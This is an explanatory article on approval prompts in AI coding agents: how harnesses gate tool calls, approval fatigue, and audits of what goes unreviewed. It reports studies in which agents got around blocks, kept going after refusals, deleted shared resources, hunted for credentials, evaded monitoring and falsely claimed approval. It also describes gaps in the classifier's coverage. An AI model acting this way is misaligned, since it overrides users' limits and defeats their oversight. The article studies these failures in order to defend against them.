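# Approval prompts in AI agents: the actions they miss and the fatigue they cause

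## How an AI agent acts and where it asks permission

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. It may edit files, run commands, search the web or operate a browser. Most agents in wide use today write code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that products such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have millions of users. These agents often run on the user's own computer with the user's privileges, so a wrong command can delete documents, leak a password or damage a live database. Most of them can therefore show a permission prompt, which is a question that stops the agent until a person allows or refuses an action.

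A model only produces text and cannot open or change a file. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs only about 100 lines of code. It has a loop and a single tool, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. The loop works without asking anyone for permission. Developers add permission checks to the harness, and the amount they add varies widely. Codex, at the other end of the range, has policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and restrictions that the operating system enforces.

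### One task through the loop

Anthropic illustrates the loop with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the first turn the model emits a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool (here Bash, which runs shell commands) and supplies its input (`npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests). The harness checks the request against its permission settings, runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second turn the model emits calls to read `auth.ts` and the test file. In the third it emits calls to edit `auth.ts` and rerun the tests, and all three tests pass. The loop ends with the fourth response, which is plain text with no tool call. Larger jobs can repeat this cycle hundreds of times in one session, according to Zhong and colleagues.

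A gate is any point where a rule, a person or another model checks a requested tool call before it runs. When Claude Code is set to ask about each risky step, the gate for `npm test` is a small dialog, which Anthropic reproduces. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and let a model handle approvals from now on; and no.

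The job takes five tool calls. In this setting, the agent asks permission for the edit and the two test runs, but reads the two files without asking. A user who picks "don't ask again" at the first test run will not see a prompt for the second.

When the user refuses a call, the harness does not run it, and the model receives a rejection message instead of the output. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the user types a reason for the refusal, Claude Code passes it to the model and work continues. A refusal without a reason in the main conversation stops the turn.

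### Built-in tools, the shell, and clicks

The information a gate has about an action depends on the kind of tool. The harness contains the code for built-in tools, such as those that read, edit and search files, so it can identify the file the model is trying to change and apply a rule to that exact path. Its developers choose whether it asks for permission. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six harnesses and found that three (Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot) asked before a built-in tool wrote to a file inside the project, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor allowed the write without asking.

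Built-in tools cover a fixed list of operations. Real projects need more, so agents also get a shell, which can run any program. The harness passes the shell a line of text, and software that the harness's developers did not write does the rest. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration lists as its tests. The harness must judge a command in advance mostly by its text. Most harnesses ship filters that compare this text with known patterns, and Codex CLI has about 120 such rules. Claude Code also recognises a set of read-only commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, and normally runs them without a prompt.

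A user can forbid Claude Code to read a certain file. The ban applies to the built-in tools and to shell commands that the harness recognises as file commands, but Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that it does not apply to a Python script that opens the file itself.

A computer-use agent works through the screen instead. The model receives a screenshot and replies with a tool call to click or type. A gate that checks only this call has even less information about its effect than it would with a shell command, because the same click can close a window or place an order depending on what the screen shows. Soldani (2026) notes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that Claude Code can also drive a browser through sessions in which the user is already logged in. A website cannot easily distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's in those sessions.

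### Rules and modes

Users control the harness's checks with three types of rule. An allow rule lets matching tool calls run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. Because one call can match several rules, Claude Code checks them in a fixed order: deny, ask, then allow. Anthropic says a more specific rule gets no priority. A deny rule for every command of Amazon's cloud tool (`aws *`) therefore also blocks the harmless listing command `aws s3 ls`, even if the user has separately allowed it.

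Other harnesses check for the same three outcomes in a different order. Docker's *Permissions* lists the order as deny, allow, ask. If a broad "ask" rule and a narrow "allow" rule both match a call, Claude Code stops to ask, while Docker's order lets the call run. A person who carries habits from one product to the other can therefore make mistakes.

Rules cover particular tools and commands, and a permission mode sets the baseline for everything else. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, ranging from one that prompts the user about nearly every change to one that prompts about almost nothing. The last column below shows how each mode applies to the test-fixing job if the user has written no rules.

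| Mode | What runs without a prompt | The edit and the two test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) | Reads | The harness asks about all three |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working directory | It asks about the test runs only |
| `plan` | Reads, and exploratory commands that a model approves where auto mode is available | It normally blocks the edit until the user approves a plan |
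| `auto` | Most actions, with a second model checking the riskier ones | The edit runs; the second model decides on the test runs |
| `dontAsk` | Reads and whatever the user has approved beforehand | It refuses all three |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | All three run |

Even in the most permissive mode, deny rules still block actions and explicit ask rules still require approval. A command to delete the user's home directory also brings up a prompt, unless the user has turned off that prompt too.

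Claude Code's default starting mode changed recently, so older descriptions of it are out of date. When Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared, Claude Code asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. From version 2.1.283 on, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default, so a new user may now work for a long time before seeing a prompt. In current versions, scripted runs start in Manual mode instead, and the harness denies any call that needs approval if no rule or program approves it.

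Modes and rules determine when the agent must ask permission, but they don't limit what a program can access once it is running. Teaching slides from UT Austin treat that limit as a separate setting and assign it to a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on files and network addresses.

### Prompts from the harness and questions from the model

An agent can also stop to get information from the user. In Claude Code, the model does this by calling a tool named AskUserQuestion, for example to find out which of two databases the user meant. Developers who build their own products on the harness have to handle both kinds of pause. Anthropic tells them that one occurs when a tool needs approval and the other when the model calls AskUserQuestion. The user may not notice much difference, because in both cases work has paused until they answer.

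The harness shows a permission prompt when a rule or mode requires one for a call, even if the model judges the call harmless. The model can also ask for confirmation itself, but on another run of the same task it might go ahead without asking.

A user who wants the agent to ask before pushing code to a shared repository can write "ask me before you push" in the conversation or in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that the model reads in each session. The agent is then likely to ask. The user can also set an ask rule for `git push`, which makes the harness stop at every command that matches the rule. Anthropic states that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. Soldani proposes in his book that confusing advisory instructions with enforced controls is the most common cause of losing control over such systems, though he does not present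 this as a measured result.

Some evidence supports the weaker claim that instructions often fail. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to either. In 56 of these reports, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. In 38 of the 56, the model ignored the instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. In 28, the model no longer had the instruction because the harness had condensed a long session into a summary that omitted it. Some reports involved both problems. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer receives.

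Answering the model's question also doesn't grant permission for the action. If the model asks "Shall I push now?" and the user types "yes", that reply is only text in the conversation. In Manual mode, the push still goes to the permission gate like any other shell command, and the user has to approve it again. A session without questions doesn't show that the model had nothing worth asking, because Auto mode nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, and `dontAsk` mode refuses the question tool altogether.

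### Why an agent may do harm

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and draws several of its examples from a log of internal incidents.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but takes a step the user would not have approved. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Both agents overreached, meaning they acted beyond what the user had asked for or authorised. This kind of overreach is hard to spot because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving.

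An agent may also make an honest mistake about the consequences of an action, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. Some errors are simpler. In one report that Zhong and colleagues gathered, an agent meant to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unquoted tilde as the name of that directory.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and the agent that reads them does the attacker's task instead of the user's.

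Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it tests every model it releases for this behavior but did not see it in practice.

The frequency of each reason is uncertain. In the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues counted 50 cases in which the model had widened the scope of its task, 27 in which it had used a tool incorrectly and 21 of prompt injection. In the largest group, 76 cases, the model did something other than what the user wanted, such as deleting files it should have renamed. These cases fit the four reasons less well. People report only the harm that they notice and think worth reporting, so these figures show that each kind of case occurs but are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

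Anthropic argues that the remedy in all four cases is to block the action. But whether the model itself asks permission depends on why it is taking the action. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy has no doubt that would lead it to ask, and an overeager one may assume it has permission. One that follows an attacker's instructions, or a goal of its own, may have strong reasons not to ask. A prompt that the harness enforces appears whether or not the model has doubts or admits them, provided the action reaches the permission check, but it still relies on the person who answers.

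Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention to permission prompts as the number of prompts grows. Zhong and colleagues describe how some users end up approving everything blindly or turning the prompts off.

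## What an approval controls when the agent chooses the route

A permission prompt works like a lock because a step cannot run until someone with authority approves it. How much control a lock gives depends on what it is attached to. A permissive action link, for example, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s so that nobody could use weapons stationed in allied countries without a code from the American chain of command. The lock interrupts the circuit that an arming signal must travel along for the weapon to detonate as designed. The engineers know the circuit because they designed it, and they can spend years closing off every other electrical path to the detonators. If they succeed, withholding the code prevents detonation. The weapon has no goal, so it does not try other routes while it is locked.

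A user gives an agent a goal, such as "get the nightly report running again", and the model picks the steps. There may be a dozen ways to get the report running, nobody has listed them, and an approval prompt interrupts only one. After a refusal, the goal is still in the conversation and the tools are still available, so if the loop continues, the model may try a different step towards the same goal. Users often want this, but it also means that refusing a command may not prevent the outcome they were worried about.

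### Act, effect and outcome

Suppose the report fails because the disk is full, and the agent asks to run a command that deletes old rows from a customer database. The act is the command. The effect is the change it makes, here the removal of the rows. The outcome is the situation the user ends up with, here a working report and a year of missing customer history.

Suppose an agent trying to free up space asks to run a command that deletes rows of customer data. If the user refuses only that command, the agent can still delete the same rows with another one. Refusing the effect ("delete no customer data") rules out all of those commands but still lets the agent free up space by compressing old log files, which the user would probably welcome. To end the whole effort, the user also has to withdraw the goal.

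An approval can also allow changes that the task doesn't call for. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission decisions and surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent used that access to change other projects too.

An approval prompt describes an action, but the person answering it mostly cares about the action's effects. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish refusing one action, such as reading a passwords file, from refusing a whole approach, such as any action that needs the password. In Claude Code, the harness enforces the narrower ban, but a user can express the broader one only in the typed reason for a refusal, as text for the model to follow.

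### Complete mediation, and time to intervene

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the rule of complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object, such as a file or database record, is authorised. The rule applies however many routes lead to the object. A prompt before `git push` checks a command, whereas a server that rejects unauthorised changes to a project's main branch protects the branch whichever program sends the change. GitHub applies this kind of check to its own coding agent, which, as Salerno and colleagues note, can push to a dedicated branch but not directly to the default one.

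Permission prompts in coding agents generally fall short of complete mediation, which checks every access for authority. For example, a Python script can open a file that Claude Code is forbidden to read. Even complete mediation would not be enough, because an authority check only establishes whether the account making a request has the right to make it. An agent running under the user's account usually has that right, even when the user would object. Sending every request to a reviewer also doesn't help if the reviewer approves them all.

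In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, considered machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. He warned that anyone who uses such a machine should be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

An approval prompt partly addresses Wiener's warning, because it pauses the agent while a person decides. But the warning concerned information as well as speed. A user who has plenty of time but can't tell what a command will do is hardly better off than one who sees the command too late to stop it. When a step runs without a prompt, the warning applies in full, and the user depends on the model having understood the goal as the user meant it.

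OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw failures that its tests before deployment had not captured, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it added monitoring of the agent's full sequence of actions, or trajectory. This monitoring can detect harm that builds up from steps that each look acceptable, which a reviewer who judges one tool call at a time may miss.

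### Three conditions for control

A harmful action can escape an approval system at three points. It may run without reaching a reviewer at all. It may reach a reviewer who doesn't recognise the harm and allows it. Or the reviewer may refuse it and the agent may then cause the same harm by another route. Control requires all three gaps to be closed, and each has a rate:

share stopped = coverage × detection rate × share of refusals that hold

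Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, either a person or a model, who can refuse them before they run. Reading a log afterward does not increase coverage. The detection rate is the share of covered harmful actions that the reviewer refuses. A refusal holds if the agent does not then cause the same harmful effect another way during the task.

The multiplication is exact, even if the factors aren't independent, provided that each one is measured on the right group of actions. If testers measure detection with obviously dangerous commands, the figure won't apply to a workplace where most harmful requests are subtle. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which people refused only 143 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. With similar reviewers and commands, approval prompts would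 stop at most 13.6% of the commands, even if every command triggered a prompt and every refusal held.

The formula measures control only if all routes to the same harmful effect count as one attempt. Suppose the agent tries to delete the customer rows by three routes. The user refuses the first two, but the third runs without a prompt and deletes the rows. A count of tool calls would show that the gate stopped two of three harmful actions, even though the harm occurred. The three calls should instead count as one attempt that reached a reviewer, was refused and still went ahead.

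Repeating a harmful request also raises the chance that a reviewer will approve it. If a reviewer refuses the request 90% of the time and each answer is independent, they will refuse it three times in a row only about 73% of the time. Real answers are unlikely to be independent, since remembering a refusal may make a reviewer more likely to refuse again, while fatigue may make them less likely to.

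The formula does not account for the work that review disrupts. A reviewer who refuses every action has a perfect detection rate but stops the work, so the detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks.

### What agents do after a block

In 2026, several groups measured how agents behave when a system error, an operating system restriction or an automatic rule stops them. None of the experiments had a person click "no" at a permission prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about the last factor.

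Agents often keep working long after they have seen evidence that they are blocked. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took software repair tasks that an agent could solve and broke the environment, in some cases so that only outside help could restore progress. They marked the step at which each agent had seen enough evidence to recognise the problem, on average after about 7.5 steps. Across eight models, the agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps.

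In 3.89% of those runs, the agent made at least one request that the researchers classed as unsafe, such as trying to read protected credentials or disabling the tests it was supposed to pass. Every such request came after the agent had evidence that it was stuck. The rate was 18.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and lower for the other models.

Persistence can also be harmless. In *Permission Denied* (2026), Davidovich, Amar and colleagues at Accomplish AI ran twelve coding agents with and without limits on network, files and privileges that organisations commonly impose. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the limits raised the share of runs that stopped early only from 2.4% to 2.7%, and the share that ran out of time from 12.0% to 16.4%. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs of one model on two tasks. They attributed 97% of the extra cost to the agent leaving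 the blocked path and rebuilding what it needed another way, for example by compiling software it could no longer download. The restrictions blocked an action, but when a run succeeded, the user still got the outcome by permitted means, which would normally satisfy an organisation that sets such limits.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model continue them, playing both the user and the tools. The continuation led to an edit that failed because the file was read-only. Each of three models took some action to get past the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. An error message doesn't show whether somebody protected the file on purpose, and the models tended to treat the error as a fault to repair.

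Lim and Neo then repeated the sessions with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to zero sessions. Kimi K3 still did it in 13, and in one of those it acknowledged the rule, then looked for a way around it. Stating the limit clearly therefore made a very large difference, at least in a simulation, though not for every model. They did not test any Claude models.

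Other set-ups produce far lower rates. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) switched off the permission prompts of several coding agents and put an automatic gate in front of a mock service. Three of the agents met situations that gave them a reason to make a forbidden request, for instance after the service had refused a permitted one. They attempted one in 5 of 90 steps, all 5 by the same agent, and the gate blocked every attempt. This is a small study by a single researcher. But 5 in 90 and 90 in 100 can't both describe agents in general, so anyone who wants a figure for their own agent will have to measure it with their own model and restrictions.

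There is less evidence from ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions and reports severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of them. Its examples of severe misbehaviour include agents that merged code into the main branch without authorisation and agents that falsely claimed a reviewing agent had approved their work. The 2% is a share of sessions, not of refusals, so it can't be used to estimate how often a refusal fails to stop an agent.

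Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while, the agent stopped asking and carried on working. The user believed that it had found a way around the refusals, but could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits. This single recollection doesn't show how often agents get around refusals, but it suggests that the rate would be hard to measure, because the person who refused may not be able to tell whether the refusal held.

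### Wording, a way out, and a limit on attempts

Harness developers can influence how well a model complies with a refusal. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) advises that the message the model receives should name who or what refused and state that the action was not performed, because a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. But the guide says it is an open question whether models retry a refused action in a different form, and it warns that wording can discourage this but not prevent it.

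*LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guardrail that checks tool calls against rules. When denials came without feedback, Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, so many of the calls were repeats. Adding feedback reduced blocked calls across all five models from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered from 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%, by meeting the missing requirement, such as getting the user's confirmation, and then making the call again. Unlike an automatic rule, a tired person might check a repeated request less carefully.

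Giving agents a legitimate way to stop had a larger effect. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Unsafe requests made after the evidence had arrived fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. However, in ten runs the agent handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry, and the smaller of two Qwen coding models handed over the problem in only 19.7% of the runs where it should have.

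In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has a second model decide on the riskier calls. When it blocks one, the agent receives a message telling it to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. This limit applies even if the agent ignores the message, but it counts only attempts that the second model recognises and blocks.

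### Honest mistakes and cooperative agents

One objection is that this argument treats review as a contest, when most agents aren't competing with their users. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy will issue the usual command. If that command triggers a prompt and the user replies that the database is shared, the reply corrects the belief the plan depended on. On this view, approval prompts are worth having even if they miss some actions, and a cooperative agent will respect a refusal even when other routes are left open.

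The objection is largely right for honest mistakes. The formula doesn't imply that a partial gate is worthless, and a refusal that corrects a false belief should nearly always hold. The results for the two models that dropped to zero once they had a written rule are consistent with this, as are the low numbers in Dhuri's study.

An agent's cooperation is less reassuring about whether prompts cover the actions that matter, because an agent that isn't trying to avoid approval may well choose a wrong command that runs without a prompt. An overeager agent cooperates with the user's goal but sometimes breaks the user's limits to reach it, as happened in nearly all of Lim and Neo's sessions without a written rule. Such an agent can obey "don't run this command" and still produce the effect the user was trying to prevent.

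A refusal also changes which actions the agent tries next. After a reviewer refuses an action that triggered a prompt, the agent's remaining routes include those that don't trigger one, so the average coverage of approval prompts may overstate the protection against a second attempt. There is little reason to expect an agent that follows an attacker's instructions or pursues a goal of its own to respect a refusal, so the user has to rely on limits that the system enforces.

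A person can make a refusal more likely to work by naming the effect to avoid and saying what should happen to the goal, for example, "Don't delete customer data. If the report can't run without that, stop and tell me." This has a small drawback in Claude Code, where the agent continues after a refusal that includes a reason but stops after a bare "no". Kimi K3's 13 sessions are a reason not to rely on wording alone when a mistake would be serious. Database permissions that prevent the agent's account from deleting customer rows would protect them however the model interprets the refusal.

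### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. They must also be able to decide against using the system, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

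Understanding the system and interpreting its output help a person detect problems. The power to halt the system affects whether a refusal holds. A "no" at a prompt blocks one step, while halting the system also stops it from pursuing the goal. Article 14 sets no figure for coverage and does not generally require a person to approve actions in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where, with some exemptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. A provider could therefore comply without any permission prompts, or fail to comply despite using many, if the people answering them had no way to understand what they were approving.

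The duty applies only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, and systems for listed purposes in areas such as hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A general coding agent does not become high-risk because it can edit files or run commands, but a company that used one to rank job applicants would probably be covered. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

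## Finding the actions that no one reviews

Developers usually document which of a harness's tool calls go to a reviewer, so users can work out much of its coverage by reading the documentation. An audit starts with an effect the user wants to prevent, such as the loss of customer records. The user lists every way the agent could cause it, then notes which gate decides on each one and whether that gate can refuse. Logs and written instructions don't count as gates.

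Routes to the same action can look very different. An agent could change a customer record by editing a data file, running a database program, sending a web request, using a connected service, handing the job to another agent or clicking "save" on an admin page.

The table below applies this audit to Claude Code in auto mode, its default for new interactive sessions. The table is based on Anthropic's current documentation. Anthropic calls the reviewing model the classifier. A connector links the agent to an outside service such as an email account, usually through a standard called MCP. A subagent is a helper that the main agent starts to do part of the job.

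| Route | What reviews the action | What runs without review |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files in the working directory | The classifier, for a short list of protected files only | All other edits |
| Editing files elsewhere | The classifier | Edits that an allow rule covers |
| Shell commands | The classifier; a person, for recognised deletions of critical folders | Recognised read-only commands, and commands that an allow rule covers |
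| Web requests | The classifier | Requests that an allow rule covers |
| Outside services | The classifier; a person, if the organisation or the tool requires it | Calls that an allow rule covers |
| Subagents | The classifier, before the subagent starts and during its work | The subagent's ordinary edits in the working directory |
| Clicks and typing in a browser | The classifier; the VS Code extension has its own procedure | Actions that an allow rule covers |
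| Programs that make tool calls (Code Mode) | The classifier, once for the whole program | The separate calls inside the program |

Claude Code applies the user's rules first, so most allow rules approve a matching call before it reaches the classifier. Each such rule can therefore reduce the number of calls the classifier checks. Edits to protected files are an exception and go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches. These files include Git's own data, the scripts that run when a shell opens, and Claude Code's configuration.

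A rule change can make review more lenient without leaving any action unreviewed. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the classifier's default rules blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch. The current rules allow them unless something else about the push is suspicious. The classifier still reviews these pushes, but a user who relied on the old rule has lost a protection.

### Subagents, programs and background processes

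The classifier checks a subagent's work at three points. It reads the task before the subagent starts because, according to Anthropic, the main agent's instruction would look like a user's request once inside the subagent and so seem fully authorised. Each action the subagent takes then goes through the same steps as in the main session, so ordinary project edits skip review there too. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report. If it finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, but with a warning. This last check doesn't add to coverage because the actions have already happened.

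In Code Mode, the model writes a program that makes tool calls as it runs. The classifier reads the program beforehand but doesn't check each call. The user's deny and ask rules still apply, although Anthropic warns that the agent can run shell commands in forms those rules don't match. A single review may be enough when the program names everything it will change, but it is much weaker when the program acts on whatever a search returns, because nobody knows the targets until the program runs.

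Some processes act without making tool calls. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that hooks (programs that users set to run at certain points in a session) and MCP servers run directly on the user's machine even when shell commands run in a sandbox. The permission gate can check the agent's request to an MCP server, but not each action the server takes in response. To cover those actions, an auditor has to examine the server or put the whole session inside a sandbox.

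Even manual mode, which is meant to let a person review changes, can miss some. Claude Code's shell sandbox has an optional setting that lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, these commands can then modify files without asking, even where the file-editing tool would have asked. A user who sees prompts for edits could easily assume that every file change produces one.

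### When a gate breaks or goes unanswered

An audit should also record what happens when a reviewer fails to answer. If Anthropic's server is reviewing actions and returns no verdict on one, Claude Code denies that action. When Claude Code recognises an attempt to delete a critical folder, such as the home directory, it shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown in the terminal and denies the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further attempts immediately until the user sends a new message. Anthropic says the check can miss some deletion commands and that other kinds of command can delete the same folders.

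Other failures leave the action unchecked. If the classifier is unavailable when a subagent finishes, the main agent gets the report with a note to verify the work. If the shell sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, according to Anthropic. Administrators can configure Claude Code not to start in that case.

The user can test the resulting table by asking the agent to make a harmless change through each route in a scratch project. Claude Code can write a debug log that records each request it sends to the classifier. The log has no entry when Anthropic's server reviews the action, so a missing entry doesn't prove that an action went unreviewed.

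An audit also goes out of date. Before version 2.1.236, for example, auto mode kept any allow rule for Monitor, a tool that runs shell commands. A rule covering the whole tool let those commands run without the classifier checking them. Auto mode now suspends such rules, so an audit from before the change would be wrong about that tool.

### How other harnesses differ

Zhong and colleagues also compared how their six harnesses handled shell commands and writes outside the project. The defaults differed more for these actions than for writes inside the project. The Claude Code row describes prompts in the style of Manual mode, not Claude Code's current default.

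| Harness | Built-in tool writes outside the project | Default filter on shell commands | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | About 150 rules | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Refuses | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Asks | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Refuses | 75 rules | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuses | 122 rules | Optional |

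"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness asks the user whether to run it again outside. The number of filter rules is not a reliable measure of coverage, since a rule can allow a command as well as block it. But the table shows where to look first for unreviewed actions. In Cursor, built-in tools could write anywhere without asking, while shell commands ran in a sandbox. OpenCode asked about writes outside the project, but its shell had only ten filter rules and no sandbox.

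The list of routes also differs between harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues found that eight of their eleven harnesses supported MCP and that Aider had no subagents. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI underneath itself, so an auditor has to work out which program's gates apply to each action.

### A stress test of the project-edit exemption

The largest exemption in Claude Code's auto mode covers ordinary edits in the working directory. Anthropic exempted these edits so that routine coding wouldn't have to wait for a classifier, and because users can review them through version control. But Zhong and colleagues note that version control misses files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or very large. Even when a file is tracked, the user reviews the edit after it is made, and another program may already have acted on the new contents.

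In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts they wrote for the test. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which things the agent may change, how widely, or at what risk. For example, a prompt might ask the agent to clean up old branches without specifying which ones.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, describes the design in more detail. The four jobs in the prompts were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up artifacts, which are files that builds and other processes leave behind. For each job, the researchers combined four levels of specificity, four sizes of possible damage and two levels of risk to make 32 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in auto mode and took 253 actions that changed something.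 Claude Opus then judged whether each action was safe and whether the gate had made the right decision, and people checked its judgments.

Of the 253 actions, 93, or 36.8%, were project edits that never reached the classifier. It reviewed the other 160. The totals and error rates together give the number of unsafe actions on each route:

| Route | Unsafe actions | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
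| Project edits, without review | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 27 | 64 |
| Both | 142 | 27 | 115 |

Auto mode therefore let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

In the control formula, coverage was 64% (91 of 142) and the detection rate was 30% (27 of 91), which multiply to 19%. The study counted separate actions, so it can't show how many of the 27 blocks held. Poor detection mattered more than the exemption for edits. If the classifier had also reviewed the 51 unsafe edits and caught them at the same rate, it would have stopped about 42 of the 142 actions instead of 27. With perfect judgement but the same coverage, it would have stopped 91.

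Artifact cleanup had the highest false negative rate of the four jobs, at 92.9%. When the command-line program the agent expected was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. These edits were exempt from review, but the agent need not have been trying to avoid review, since its usual tool was missing. Ji and colleagues conclude that auto mode is built on the assumption that dangerous actions pass through the shell, while agents routinely get the same effects by editing files.

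The classifier was better at spotting actions with broad effects. According to BestHub, its false negative rate was 94.4% when an action affected a single object and 77.6% when it could affect a wider group. Its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8% in tasks that the researchers made to look riskier. Both results suggest that the classifier responded to how dangerous an action looked, which helps less when an agent mistakenly deletes one ordinary-looking item that belongs to somebody else.

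### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues don't claim that this figure is wrong and attribute the difference from their own result to the workload. They chose prompts in which the limits of the user's permission were unclear, while Anthropic used 52 overreaching actions from its employees' real sessions. An employee had refused each of those actions or someone had flagged it later, so Anthropic's set included only actions that somebody had noticed.

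The two headline figures also measure different things. The 81.0% includes edits that the classifier never saw, whereas Anthropic's 17% describes the classifier's own decisions, so 70.3% is the closer comparison. The gap is still large, but the choice of tasks could plausibly explain much of it.

Neither figure gives the miss rate for ordinary work, because AmPermBench contains far more ambiguous requests than most users are likely to make. Ambiguity also makes the labels less certain, since reasonable people could disagree about whether "clean up" covers a particular file. The study is better evidence that the gap exists, and that an ordinary agent will use it without being told to, than of how often this happens.

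Anthropic still lists edits in the working directory among the actions that skip the classifier, except edits to protected files. *Shall We Approve?*, an October 2026 paper that compares approval systems, describes the same behaviour in its tests of Claude Code 2.1.288. Those tests used another company's model as the classifier, so they confirm which actions skip review but can't show whether Anthropic's classifier has improved since April.

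A user can narrow the exemption by writing an ask or deny rule for the files that matter, because Claude Code applies the user's rules first. Such a rule works well for the editing tool but, like a ban on reading a file, may not apply to a script that the agent runs from the shell.

### What 290 reports of damage show about guardrails

Rules that don't apply in the shell are common in the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 were issues that users filed on GitHub. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). These counts can't be used to rank the products, because nobody knows how many hours people spent using each one.

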